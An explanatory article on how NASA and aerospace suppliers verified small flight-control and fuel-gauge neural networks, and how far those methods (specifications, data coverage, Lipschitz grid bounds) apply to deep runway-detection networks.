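# Early aerospace verification methods for neural networks and their use on deep perception networks

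## Neural networks in flight control and in perception

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which engineers set by training the network on examples instead of writing rules by hand. In the 1990s aerospace engineers began to put small networks into aircraft, because a network could store a lot of aerodynamic data in little memory or adjust a flight controller after the aircraft was damaged. Between the late 1990s and about 2010, NASA, Boeing, avionics suppliers and several universities developed ways to show that such networks could be trusted in flight control and fuel gauging. The networks that now attract most attention interpret camera images, so that an aircraft can find a runway or a car can keep to its lane. They are far larger, and engineers have not settled on a way to show that they are safe.

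Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) suggested in *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review written with the Swedish vehicle industry, that the older aerospace work could help with the newer networks. Judging that suggestion requires some knowledge of what the early networks were and what made them checkable.

### How a network computes, and how engineers train it

The basic unit of a neural network is the artificial neuron. It multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed curve f, called the activation function, to give the output y = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ). NASA's early networks used the hyperbolic tangent for f, which is almost straight near zero and levels off at −1 and +1. This curvature lets a large enough network approximate practically any smooth function, whereas a network without it could compute only a weighted sum of its inputs.

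Neurons side by side form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the final output are called "hidden". A deep network has several hidden layers, though Borg and colleagues note that the exact number needed is debatable.

Training sets the weights. It starts from pairs of inputs and correct outputs. A computer runs the network on the inputs, squares the differences between its outputs and the correct ones, and adds them up into one error figure. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Mackall, Nelson and Schumann (2002), in *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems*, a NASA guide, explain the method used for the agency's flight networks, Levenberg–Marquardt optimisation. Each step changes the weights w to

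w − (H + λI)⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of the error, H describes its curvature, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. With a large λ the method takes cautious steps straight downhill. As λ shrinks, the method relies more on the curvature and closes in on the minimum much faster.

A network can reach a low error without learning anything useful. The guide describes a trial in which the software reported success after only 100 rounds because the correct outputs were so small that the error had already dropped below the default stopping threshold of 0.001.

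### What verification and validation ask

Mackall and colleagues use an old engineering distinction. Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether that specification suits the product's intended use.

In conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it. They cannot do this for a trained neural network, because its code is short and generic and its behaviour depends on the weights. *Knowledge-Based Aircraft Automation* (Broderick, 1997) is an early plan for evaluating a neural flight controller before NASA flew it on an F-15. Broderick concluded that neural networks came from such a different paradigm that they needed a new framework for verification and validation. He started from NASA's standard software process and extended it.

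### The Intelligent Flight Control System

That F-15 became the main test bed for the early work. Mackall and colleagues count at least ten aircraft that suffered major flight control failures over the preceding 30 years, with more than 1,100 deaths. A conventional controller assumes that the rudder, elevators and other surfaces respond as designed, so a jammed or missing surface makes its calculations unreliable. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme (IFCS) aimed to build a controller that could adjust to such failures. NASA's fact sheet *Intelligent Flight Control System* (2002) lists verification and validation procedures for flight-critical neural software among the programme's objectives, along with flying the networks and demonstrating recovery from simulated failures. Boeing, West Virginia University, the Georgia Institute of Technology and a software research institute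 in West Virginia took part.

The aircraft was a heavily modified F-15 with extra control surfaces (canards) ahead of the wing, nozzles that could redirect engine thrust, and fully electronic flight controls.

NASA's first network, which was pre-trained, was used only to store stability and control derivatives, which a flight controller needs if it works from a model of the aircraft. These coefficients describe how strongly the forces and turning moments on the aircraft change when another quantity changes. One of them gives the change in pitching moment for each degree of angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engineers normally keep these values in large tables, but this network stored them in its weights, which the engineers froze before flight.

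The sample specification in the NASA guide shows how small the problem was. The network had eight inputs: Mach number, altitude, angle of attack, sideslip angle, and the positions of four kinds of control surface. It consisted of separate subnetworks that each took three to five of those inputs and together produced 44 coefficients about 40 times a second. No error could exceed roughly 15% of a coefficient's range, and the typical error had to stay under 5%. The software limited each input to the trained range before passing it to the network, so a Mach number of 1.7 became 1.6.

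The first generation of the IFCS design placed this network in a chain with three other parts:

- A parameter identification algorithm estimated the real coefficients from sensor readings as the aircraft flew.
- A second network, the Dynamic Cell Structure, took the differences between those estimates and the pre-trained values and organised them by flight condition. It held a set of points, each standing for a region of flight conditions, and answered a new input with the values stored at the nearest point. Its points and connections kept changing in flight, which made it an online-learning network.
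- A controller combined the baseline coefficients with the corrections and recalculated its feedback settings ten times a second.

In 1999 the programme flew the pre-trained network and the controller 15 times. In 2003 it added the learning parts in an open-loop test, in which the aircraft recorded the corrections but the controller did not act on them.

Those flights also provided an unusually clear example of the gap between verification and validation. Williams-Hayes (2004) reports in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* that the team trained the network on data for square engine nozzles, while the aircraft flew with round ones. Nobody noticed until the 1999 flights were over, although the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. A network can match such data to within every error limit and still supply the wrong numbers, because the data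 describe another configuration. NASA's 2002 fact sheet still says the 1999 flights showed that the network gave correct stability data. When the programme resumed in 2001, the team left the mistake in place to see whether the learning parts would find it. In the 2003 flights, the identification algorithm computed a change of more than 50% in the coefficient that links pitching moment to angle of attack.

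The second generation corrected errors in the aircraft's response whatever their cause, and no longer tried to work out what had changed. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, a programme summary, calls this design "direct adaptive". Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the steps in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. A reference model turns the pilot's stick movement into the response the aircraft should show. The controller then calculates the control surface positions that should produce that response. Its model of the aircraft is imperfect, so an error remains, and a conventional feedback loop corrects part of it. The network adds a further command, U = WᵀB, where W holds the weights and B is a list of products of sensor readings, control commands and constants.

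During flight, the software continuously changes the weights W at a rate that depends on the tracking error and on B. An extra term in the update rule restrains the growth of the weights. To test the design without damaging the aircraft, the team had software hold a tail surface a few degrees out of position or distort the canard commands. For safety, the team relied on a stability proof and a set of limiters.

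How engineers check a neural network depends on whether it keeps learning during operation. Once the weights are frozen, the same input always gives the same output, and engineers can test the finished function on the ground. Zhang and Li (2019) make the same distinction in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, a review of 83 papers. Static verification may be possible for a network trained offline, while one that keeps learning needs checks during operation. The NASA guide deals mainly with pre-trained networks and leaves most questions about online learning to later research.

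### A network that finds a runway

Current work on automatic landing is a good comparison because the vehicle and safety culture are similar but the network is different. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme et al., 2026), a joint project of Airbus, Thales and French research bodies, describes a three-stage system. First, a detector draws a box around the runway in the camera image. The system crops the image to that box, and a second stage locates features such as the four runway corners. The final stage, which can be ordinary geometry with no learning, calculates the aircraft's position and attitude from those features.

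Both learned stages can use convolution, the operation behind most image networks of the past decade. A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, producing a map of where a certain pattern occurs, such as a bright edge. Later layers apply further filters to these maps to pick out larger shapes. A filter needs few weights because the same ones are used across the whole image. A 3 × 3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, while a single ordinary neuron connected to every value in a 224 × 224 colour image would need 150,528. Deep networks still have many weights in total because they stack large numbers of filters. Borg and colleagues estimate that a state-of-the-art network can have up to hundreds of millions.

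Runway detection results are good within limits. Bougacha and colleagues assembled about 110,000 synthetic images from five sources and reserved half of the airports for testing. Their operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the function must work, covers the approach from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold, within three degrees of the centreline and in clear weather. One of their detectors scored 0.967 out of 1 on a standard measure that penalises both missed runways and false alarms. The score fell to 0.81 when the detector's box had to fit the runway more tightly to count as a detection.

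Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, trained three convolutional networks for the corner-finding stage. The training images came from the first version of the same dataset, which Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) built mostly from synthetic views and described in *LARD*. The networks had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels and ran 30 to 60 times a second on a laptop.

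Perception networks resemble older flight-control networks in that engineers train them beforehand and then fix the weights, as NASA did with its table of coefficients. A runway detector is pre-trained, so it does not raise the hardest problem of the second IFCS generation, weights that change in flight.

### Four properties of the early networks

The early verification methods relied on four features of the networks they were used to verify. The pre-trained IFCS network had all four, and the online-learning networks had some of them.

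**A few physical inputs.** Each input to the coefficient network was a quantity with a unit and a known range, so an engineer could tell whether a value made sense and force it back into range if it did not. The small number of inputs also made thorough testing practical. Ten values for each of three to five inputs give between 1,000 and 100,000 combinations. The corner-finding network takes more than 150,000 values, and none of them means much alone, since the brightness of one pixel cannot be checked against a flight envelope. Engineers can still describe the landing conditions physically, by distance, angle and weather, but the network receives only their effect on the image.

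**A reference function.** For any flight condition in the database, engineers could look up the coefficient that the network should produce and measure its error. They had no such table for an aircraft with unforeseen damage, so for the second generation they compared the aircraft's motion with the desired response. Simulators provide a partial substitute for image networks. The camera's position is known for every simulated image, so engineers can calculate where the runway corners must appear. No formula gives the correct answer for an arbitrary photograph. Bougacha and colleagues found that the runway corners in a public database were typically a few metres off, which was enough to spoil the synthetic labels, so they had to recalibrate the database for each image source. A detector that they trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images and poorly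 on every other source. Good results in one simulator are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform in another, and even weaker evidence of how it will perform with a real camera.

The NASA specification allowed the coefficient network less than 512 kilobytes of permanent memory, including program code. That is enough for at most about 130,000 weights at four bytes each. Analyzing every weight mathematically is realistic at that size, but many of the same calculations become too slow or too coarse to be useful for networks with hundreds of millions of weights.

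**Engineers could limit the flight-control networks' outputs or correct them by feedback.** The coefficients had known valid ranges, and a monitor could reject values outside them. In the second generation, a bad command from the network showed up as an error in the aircraft's motion, which the rest of the controller could counteract. A camera network's output, however, is usually the measurement that the controller relies on. If the network places the runway 50 metres too far left, the controller will steer accurately towards the wrong place, and the tracking error will look small. Detecting the mistake requires an independent check. Valentin and colleagues, for example, test whether the predicted corners fit the known shape of the runway.

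### Where the idea of transfer comes from

The suggestion that the older aerospace methods could be used on deep perception networks is based on a literature search. Borg and colleagues began with 14 papers on the safety of machine learning in autonomous vehicles and other physical systems, then followed references backwards and forwards until they had 64. Two clusters stood out, with 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, mostly about adaptive flight control, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, mostly about cars. Borg and colleagues noted that aerospace safety standards have requirements similar to those of ISO 26262, the car industry's standard. They therefore hypothesised that "considerable knowledge transfer between the domains is possible now", but left the transfer itself for later work.

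The counts are weaker support than they look because they show only when people wrote about the subject, not whether a method for a small flight controller works on images. The first cluster is also partly a result of the search method, since the team included a 2003 survey of NASA work among its 14 starting papers to reach research from the early 2000s. Most of that research concerned adaptive controllers, whereas Borg and colleagues mostly limited their discussion to networks trained before deployment. The smaller body of work on pre-trained networks is therefore the closest match for a runway detector.

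Probabilistic methods were especially popular in the 2002–2007 papers, but the 49 practitioners in their survey rated them the least promising of five approaches. The respondents preferred simulated test cases, which 18 called extremely promising. They were self-selected and none claimed to be a machine learning expert, so their ratings are better evidence of what industry wanted in 2017 than of what works. One experienced aerospace manager surveyed remarked that what people now call machine learning was called neural nets 30 years earlier. The review's specific recommendations to car makers mostly concern process, such as keeping training data and network design under the same version control as code.

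The most direct successors to the early programmes today are in aviation itself. Besides the landing projects, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites several efforts to certify airborne machine learning whose failure would have limited consequences, including a classifier for runway signs. The car industry is the other main audience, through the work of Borg and colleagues and the research that followed. Zhang and Li discuss the IFCS in a review that also covers industrial control, electricity grids and medical devices, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) names railways as another adjacent field. These industries face the same problem, but that does not show they have adopted the aerospace methods. Even for aircraft, according to the same paper, assuring a neural network often amounts to measuring its accuracy on data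 held back from training.

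## Requirements, operating limits and training data

Accuracy on held-back data means little until engineers have stated what a network must compute, under which conditions and how much error is acceptable. Aviation safety assurance assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, as Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues explain in *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (2016), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Engineers normally break down the requirements for a whole system until each part, including each piece of software, has its own specification. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) argues that this step is impossible for a neural network. A system requirement may limit catastrophic failures to fewer than one in a billion flight hours, but that limit cannot be translated into a specification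 of what the network should output. Engineers did, however, write such a specification for the network that stored coefficients for NASA's F-15.

### The specification of the coefficient network

Mackall and colleagues reproduce the specification in their guide. The eight inputs had these limits:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Mach number | 0.2 to 1.6 |
| Altitude | 5,000 to 50,000 feet |
| Angle of attack | −4° to 20°, but only to 14° above Mach 0.85 and below 25,000 feet |
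| Sideslip angle | 0° to 10°, ignoring its sign |
| Stabilator (movable tailplane) | −30° to 15° |
| Canard | −35° to 5° |
| Rudder | 0° to 30°, ignoring its sign |
| Aileron | −40° to 40° |

Engineers needed to know the aircraft well to set these limits. The canard could move to 15°, for example, but they modelled it only to 5° because the F-15's control schedule never moved it further. They also left out the landing configuration and the effects of the steerable engine nozzles.

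The 5% limit applied to the root-mean-square error, in addition to the 15% cap on any single error. The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error, so it gives large errors more weight. The specification's test clause uses a plain average instead, which makes the limit easier to meet. For example, a network with a 15% error at one point in five and no error at the others would have an average error of 3% but a root-mean-square error of 6.7%.

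The specification also required engineers to raise three of the main coefficients by 100%, then lower them by 50%, and confirm that the aircraft still handled acceptably. This gave them some basis for deciding how much coefficient error the controller could tolerate. The basis was rough because the handling test changed each coefficient by a share of its value, whereas the error limit was a share of its whole range.

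Even this small specification had gaps. Some subnetworks made large errors or grew too big, so the engineers narrowed their flight envelopes, but no record survived of which subnetworks these were. Mackall and colleagues also give the number of coefficients as 26 in one chapter and 44 in the specification. The specification applied to an experimental aircraft, and they warn that it contains only some of the information required for software in the stricter class.

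### Training and test points from a trusted table

The engineers generated the training data from the F-15's existing aerodynamic database. They planned 34 training sets, each with three to five input variables and roughly 500 to 100,000 records. These sizes are close to those of complete grids, since eight values for each of three inputs give 512 combinations and ten values for each of five give 100,000.

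The test points lay between the training points. In the guide's sample, at Mach 0.2 and an angle of attack of −4°, one coefficient is 0.00093 at 5° of sideslip and −0.001758 at 7.5°. The correct value for the test point halfway between, at 6.25°, is given as −0.000415, almost exactly the average of the two. The rest of the sample follows the same pattern, so the "correct" test answers came from linear interpolation between training points. Such a test can detect a network that swings wildly between the points it has learned, but not a mistake in the database or a real bend in the aerodynamics between two entries.

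The guide calls for training data that "cover the entire domain to be learned". With so few physical inputs, engineers could check this by listing every cell of the grid and looking for empty ones. The test data only had to span the full range of each input, which is a looser requirement. Ten records in which all the inputs rise together from their lowest values to their highest would meet it as worded but leave nearly all combinations untested.

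Full coverage would not have revealed the square-nozzle mistake either, because the database described the wrong configuration. Engineers therefore had to check where the data came from as well as how they were distributed. According to Borg and colleagues, a 2010 book edited by Schumann and Liu divided verification approaches into seven groups, one of which was the selection and quality of training data.

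### How a network learns and what it must know

No standard for verifying neural networks existed when NASA flew these experiments. NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Facility hired a research institute to develop a comprehensive guide. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005) presents the more promising methods from the first stage of that work.

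Control requirements for a neural network cover how it learns, such as the training algorithm, the stopping rule and the point at which the weights become fixed. Knowledge requirements cover what it must know, namely the inputs, their ranges, the correct outputs and the permitted error. The NASA specification contains both: Levenberg–Marquardt training is a control requirement, and the 15% error limit is a knowledge requirement. A network that learns online depends more on its control requirements, because engineers cannot list in advance the corrections needed after unforeseen damage.

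Engineers can write control requirements for a runway detector in much the same way. Bougacha and colleagues, for instance, trained eleven detectors with the same design and settings, varying only the training images. Knowledge requirements are harder to write because images have no reference table.

Bougacha and colleagues use average precision, a standard score for object detectors, instead of the 15% limit. The detector gives each box it draws a confidence value. Average precision combines, over all confidence thresholds, the share of boxes that are correct and the share of runways found. A box counts as correct if the area it shares with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, reaches a set minimum. The scores of 0.967 and 0.81 in the previous section correspond to minimums of 50% and 75%. Neither score limits the worst error, so a detector can score well and still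 miss some runways completely.

Engineers can work out part of the missing specification for the stage that locates the runway's corners, because geometry links an error in pixels to an error in position. Bougacha and colleagues use images 1,024 pixels wide, and their sample scenario has a 60° field of view. At a distance of 6 kilometres, one pixel spans nearly 7 metres, so a runway 45 metres wide is less than seven pixels across. Once designers have decided how large a position error the landing system can tolerate, engineers can calculate the permitted pixel error at each distance. The argument in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* is therefore too strong about accuracy, but it is more convincing about the set of images for which the network must achieve that accuracy, since nobody can list them.

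### Operating limits for a runway detector

Engineers describe that set indirectly, through an operational design domain, a term from the car industry. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) divides such a domain into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. The NASA specification had both without using the terms. Its table of ranges was a taxonomy, and the lower limit on angle of attack at high speed and low altitude belonged to an ontology.

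The LARD 2.0 dataset has a domain of this kind for landing. Besides the limits on distance and sideways position, the aircraft must approach along a path between 1.8° and 5.2° above the horizontal, with its nose between 15° down and 5° up. It may bank up to 30° to either side beyond 4.5 kilometres, 15° between 4.5 and 2.5 kilometres, and 10° within 2.5 kilometres. The permitted heading error also falls as the aircraft approaches, from 24° to 18.5°. The runway must have standard threshold markings, the row of stripes that pilots call piano keys.

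Bougacha and colleagues restricted the domain to clear weather partly because some of their image sources could not produce night scenes or bad weather. That is reasonable for a research benchmark, but engineers building an operational system would have to start with the conditions in which the aircraft needs to land and then find suitable images.

A runway detector has no direct reading of distance, bank angle or visibility, so software cannot clamp these values as NASA's did. The detector's behaviour also does not change sharply at the written boundary, because a runway looks much the same from 3.1° off the centreline as from 2.9°. Bougacha and colleagues defined a margin for runways that exceeded at least one limit but stayed within twice the permitted values. Their test images contained 53,610 runways inside the domain and 8,178 in the margin. A detector trained only on runways inside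 the domain still found 4,632 of those in the margin. A second detector, trained on both groups, found 7,808 of them, but average precision inside the domain fell from 0.967 to 0.870 because the score counted detections in the margin as false alarms. A separate function therefore has to enforce the boundary.

### How the LARD datasets were built

The first LARD dataset, by Ducoffe and colleagues, covers airports with a single runway. It combines Google Earth images with a smaller set of hand-labelled frames from real landing videos, including some difficult cases. Bougacha and colleagues extended the work to airports with several runways, since these handle about 80% of commercial traffic. They started with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 that had good enough satellite images.

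These airports have about 980 runways. For each one, the team chose ten random camera positions and orientations in each of three distance bands, then rendered the same views with five tools: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. This should have produced about 147,000 images, but roughly a quarter failed quality control. Some had the camera inside a hillside, while others had missing runway markings or surfaces that rose and fell every few tens of metres. The remaining 110,000 images are all synthetic, so the new benchmark does not measure performance on real landing footage.

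Labelling was mostly automatic. For each image source, the team placed a virtual camera pointing straight down above every runway threshold. They discarded unusable pictures by hand, labelled the threshold markings in 500 pictures, and trained a detector to find the markings in the rest. They used the camera's known position to calculate the coordinates of the runway's corners, which they could project into any landing image.

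This made the labels precise enough to use across five sources, but it also meant that a neural network helped produce the reference answers for other neural networks. If the marking detector had a consistent bias, that bias would enter both the training and test labels, and the benchmark scores would not reveal it. The manual review does not remove this risk, because it took place before the detector located the corners. NASA's aerodynamic database could also contain mistakes, as in the nozzle case, but its entries did not come from a learned detector.

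### Coverage in many dimensions

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain. Its guidance does not settle how engineers should demonstrate this, according to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes how EASA and the avionics supplier Collins Aerospace earlier proposed dividing the domain into smaller regions and checking that each contained enough examples. They demonstrated this only on mission patterns and operating environments, and judged the result by looking at a plot.

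Stefani and colleagues turn the same idea into a calculation. Engineers first merge related parameters where they safely can. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another and use those relationships to exclude impossible or harmless combinations. After that they divide each parameter's range into bins and count the combinations that contain at least one test case:

coverage = covered combinations ÷ relevant combinations.

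Only a result of 1 is sufficient. Otherwise the method produces a list of the empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new tests.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five inputs are the height difference between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until the aircraft are closest and the previous instruction. With bins of 30 feet for height and one second for time, and suitable divisions for the others, there are 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 combinations. They fixed the other aircraft in level flight and ignored the previous instruction, which left 192,000 combinations.

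Physics removed more than half of those. With the other aircraft in level flight and the pilot's own aircraft limited to 3,200 feet per minute, a dangerous encounter can develop within τ minutes only if the initial height difference is no more than

100 + 3,200τ feet,

where 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision. The team excluded larger differences, along with encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically. This left 76,416 combinations. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these, or 2.62%. The team had not collected the data with coverage in mind, yet the result shows how little a large number of records can reveal about coverage.

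The method works because engineers understand how the aircraft move, but deciding what to leave out still takes judgement. Leaving out the other aircraft's vertical speed means that even complete coverage would exclude encounters in which that aircraft climbs or descends. Leaving out encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart is also less safe than it seems, because a faulty network could direct the pilot to turn back towards the other aircraft.

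The number of combinations a dataset must cover grows quickly, as a rough calculation for LARD 2.0 shows. Three numbers describe the aircraft's position and three its orientation. Dividing the range of each into ten bins gives a million combinations in every distance band. The dataset has only about 9,800 different camera views per band, so it can cover at most 1% of the combinations. Rendering each view with five tools varies the images but adds no new positions. Engineers could exclude combinations that are unlikely in a real approach, but Stefani and colleagues note that the certification authority would have to accept these judgements about probability.

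### Deriving the domain from data

Experts may find it difficult to write down every relationship between the parameters, particularly those that involve weather. Christensen and colleagues therefore reverse the usual order and derive the domain from recorded operations. Each recorded condition xᵢ becomes the centre of a smooth bump in parameter space,

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½(x − xᵢ)ᵀΣᵢ⁻¹(x − xᵢ)),

where Σᵢ sets its width in each direction. The value is 1 at the recorded condition and falls towards 0 further away. They combine all the bumps into one score,

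α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)),

so a new condition scores highly if it lies close to one or more recorded conditions. Conditions above a chosen threshold count as inside the domain. If engineers know of conditions that must stay outside, the algorithm narrows the nearby bumps until those conditions score low enough.

The method from Christensen and colleagues can follow a domain with holes or curved edges, unlike the convex hull, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the data. In one test, they removed a region of collision-avoidance data and measured how much of it each method wrongly included. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of the points in the missing region, while their method accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% once they had supplied points from that region as examples to exclude.

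They also applied the method to 622,110 recorded states from a vertical collision-avoidance system and compared the result with the known domain. More than 99% of the sampled conditions that the method accepted were inside that domain. However, it accepted only 59% to 63% of the valid conditions, depending on the threshold, because the recordings contained no states from large parts of the domain.

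A domain built this way describes where an aircraft has operated, which may differ from where it can operate safely. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it includes any dangerous conditions in the recordings and excludes safe conditions that nobody recorded. Measuring coverage can also be circular, because engineers who draw the boundary around their data are almost guaranteed to find that the same data fill it well. The method is therefore more useful for finding relationships that experts missed than for deciding by itself where a network may operate.

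### Why covered conditions do not mean covered images

Both methods have so far dealt with collision avoidance, where the network's entire input is a few physical quantities. In that respect, the task resembles NASA's coefficient network more than a runway detector. An image network's operational design domain describes the situation in which the camera takes a picture, and countless different pictures fit the same description.

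LARD 2.0 shows that training images can cover a list of conditions and still lack variation that affects a detector's performance. All five tools rendered the same planned approaches to the same airports, so their images cover nearly the same listed conditions, but the list had no entry for texture or rendering style. The detector trained only on X-Plane images did not work as well on images from the other tools, a failure that Bougacha and colleagues attribute to X-Plane's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS and Bing Maps worked fairly well on each other's images, since both tools lay flat satellite pictures over the terrain, but did worse on images with three-dimensional scenery. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average result.

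Engineers could add more parameters, such as the colour of the runway surface, tyre marks or nearby roads, but each one multiplies the number of combinations, and many have no natural scale to divide into bins. Stefani and colleagues leave purely categorical parameters outside their method for now. Bougacha and colleagues describe another approach, by Cappi and colleagues, which turns limits on the system into quality requirements for the images. These requirements are closer to what the network receives, but engineers still have to decide which image properties matter.

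A covered bin can also contain undetected failures, because Stefani and colleagues count a bin as covered after a single test image. They add that a network's internal representation may place very different inputs close together or similar inputs far apart. Spacing tests evenly across weather, distance and angle therefore does not guarantee even coverage of the visual features that the network uses. Coverage is most useful for finding conditions that have not been tested.

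### Borrowed weights and the record of training data

Records of the training images may also be incomplete. Engineers often build an image network on a "pre-trained" backbone, a set of layers that someone has already trained on a large, general collection of photographs. They then continue training with images from their own task, and the backbone's weights may still change before the network enters service.

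NASA dealt with a simpler form of inheritance when later projects reused its coefficient network. Mackall and colleagues told those projects to check that loading had not altered the weights and that the new implementation matched the old one. These checks confirm that an aircraft carries the intended weights, but not that the original training data were suitable, so the network trained for square nozzles could have passed both.

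A pretrained backbone makes a network's training data harder to trace. An engineer could trace a wrong coefficient to one aerodynamic database, but a backbone may have been trained on millions of general photographs that nobody selected for landing. Coverage figures for the runway images do not include this earlier data, which may even contain photographs of airports in the test set. Bougacha and colleagues used different airports for training and testing so that the detector would be tested on runways it had not been trained on, but a pretrained backbone could undermine that separation without anyone on the project knowing.

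Training every layer on documented images would restore a complete record of the training data, but would usually require far more images. Engineers could instead keep a fixed copy of the backbone, document what is known about its origin and rely more heavily on independent tests. The EASA coverage rule that Stefani and colleagues cite applies to test data, so a project with a pretrained backbone could still satisfy it. But if the detector failed on an unusual runway, engineers might be unable to tell whether the failure came from their own images or from the photographs used to train the backbone.

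## Guaranteed bounds from a grid of test points

Gaps in the record of training data would matter less if engineers could show how the finished network behaves for every permitted input. Ordinary testing cannot show this, because untested inputs always remain between the tested ones. NASA's engineers tested the coefficient network halfway between its training points, where Mackall and colleagues recommend looking for unexpected jumps, but a narrow spike in the output could still lie between two test points.

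Radoslaw Zakrzewski, who worked on fuel systems at the aerospace supplier Goodrich, developed a way to rule out such spikes. He describes the full procedure in a patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, and presented it in *Verification of a trained neural network accuracy* (2001). The method applies to a network with fixed weights that replaces a large look-up table. In a fuel gauge, for example, the table might take three coefficients describing the plane of the fuel's surface and return the quantity of fuel in the tank.

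### From the corners of a cell to every point inside it

The method uses a Lipschitz constant K, an upper limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. For any two inputs v and z,

|f(v) − f(z)| ≤ K‖v − z‖,

where f is the network and ‖v − z‖ is the straight-line distance between the inputs.

Engineers first set a lower and an upper limit for each input. These limits form a box, and the software moves any value outside it to its edge. The engineers then divide the box into small cells and run the network at every corner of every cell.

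They calculate K from the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, one of Zakrzewski's formulas is

K = s × Σ |oₖ| ‖hₖ‖,

where hₖ is the list of input weights of hidden neuron k, oₖ is its output weight and s is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for the hyperbolic tangent. A neuron with input weights 3 and 4 and output weight 0.5 therefore adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to K. The formula assumes that every neuron reaches its steepest slope at once and pushes the output in the same direction, so K is usually larger than the steepest slope the network really has. Zakrzewski points out that most neurons stay below their steepest slope within any one small cell, so engineers can tighten the bounds by calculating a separate constant for each cell.

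Suppose a network with one input gives 1.0 at one test point and 1.2 at the next, the points are 0.1 apart, and K is 4. If the output rises from 1.0 as fast as K allows, it must start falling in time to reach 1.2 at the second point. The highest value it can reach is 1.3, three quarters of the way across. By the same reasoning, the lowest is 0.9, a quarter of the way across. The output therefore stays within the range 0.9 to 1.3 everywhere between the two points.

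With several inputs, Zakrzewski averages over all the corners of a cell:

ȳ − KD ≤ f(x) ≤ ȳ + KD.

Here ȳ is the average output at the corners, and D is the largest average distance from a point in the cell to those corners. In the one-input example, ȳ is 1.1 and D is 0.05, which again gives 0.9 to 1.3. The lowest and highest limits among the cells bound the output over the whole box. If they are too far apart to be useful, engineers can make the cells smaller and repeat the calculation.

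Limits on the output do not show that it is correct, so Zakrzewski also bounds the difference between the network and the table. He starts from the average error at a cell's corners and adds two allowances. One covers the difference between the slopes of the network and the table at the corners, and the other covers how much those slopes can change inside the cell. If the network follows the table closely, their slopes nearly match and the first allowance is small. The second shrinks with the square of the spacing between test points. Each test cell has to fit inside one of the table's cells, because the slope of an interpolated table changes abruptly at the borders between cells.

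With a bound of this kind, engineers could prove that a network met a limit such as NASA's 15% cap throughout the flight envelope, not just at the points they tested.

### Zakrzewski's comparison with look-up tables

The aviation industry already accepted look-up tables, and Zakrzewski argued that a fixed network should be no harder to certify. His argument runs as follows:

1. Training can be unpredictable, but a network with frozen weights always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers can therefore analyse what it computes without knowing how it learned.
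2. A table and a network both calculate their output from stored numbers with simple arithmetic. The table interpolates between its entries, while the network multiplies, adds and applies a fixed curve.
3. Engineers can read a table's output limits from its entries, because an interpolated value never lies outside the entries around it. They cannot read a network's limits from its weights, and this is the only substantial difference between the two.
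4. The grid calculation supplies the missing limits, along with the largest possible difference between the network and the table.

It follows that if an authority accepts the table, it should also accept a network that provably stays close to it.

The argument is sound for the networks Zakrzewski was considering, but he assumes that the table is already certified and that engineers can evaluate it at any input. The network reproduces any mistake in the table, such as NASA's use of data for the wrong engine nozzles.

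Engineers can ignore the training process only if their bounds cover the entire input box. A runway detector has no such bounds, so its training images remain important evidence of how it might behave on untested images.

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, extended the method to networks that use polynomials in place of the usual activation function. They also built a software tool based on these methods. At the time, the US Federal Aviation Administration was qualifying the tool for use on flight control networks.

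### Networks that read noisy sensors

Many networks are not replacements for a lookup table that takes the same inputs. For example, a fuel gauge may estimate the mass of fuel from pressure, temperature, acceleration and the travel time of ultrasonic pulses. The sensors partly measure the same things, so their readings rise and fall together, and not every combination of values within their ranges can occur. Engineers also have no reference that gives the correct fuel mass for an arbitrary set of noisy readings.

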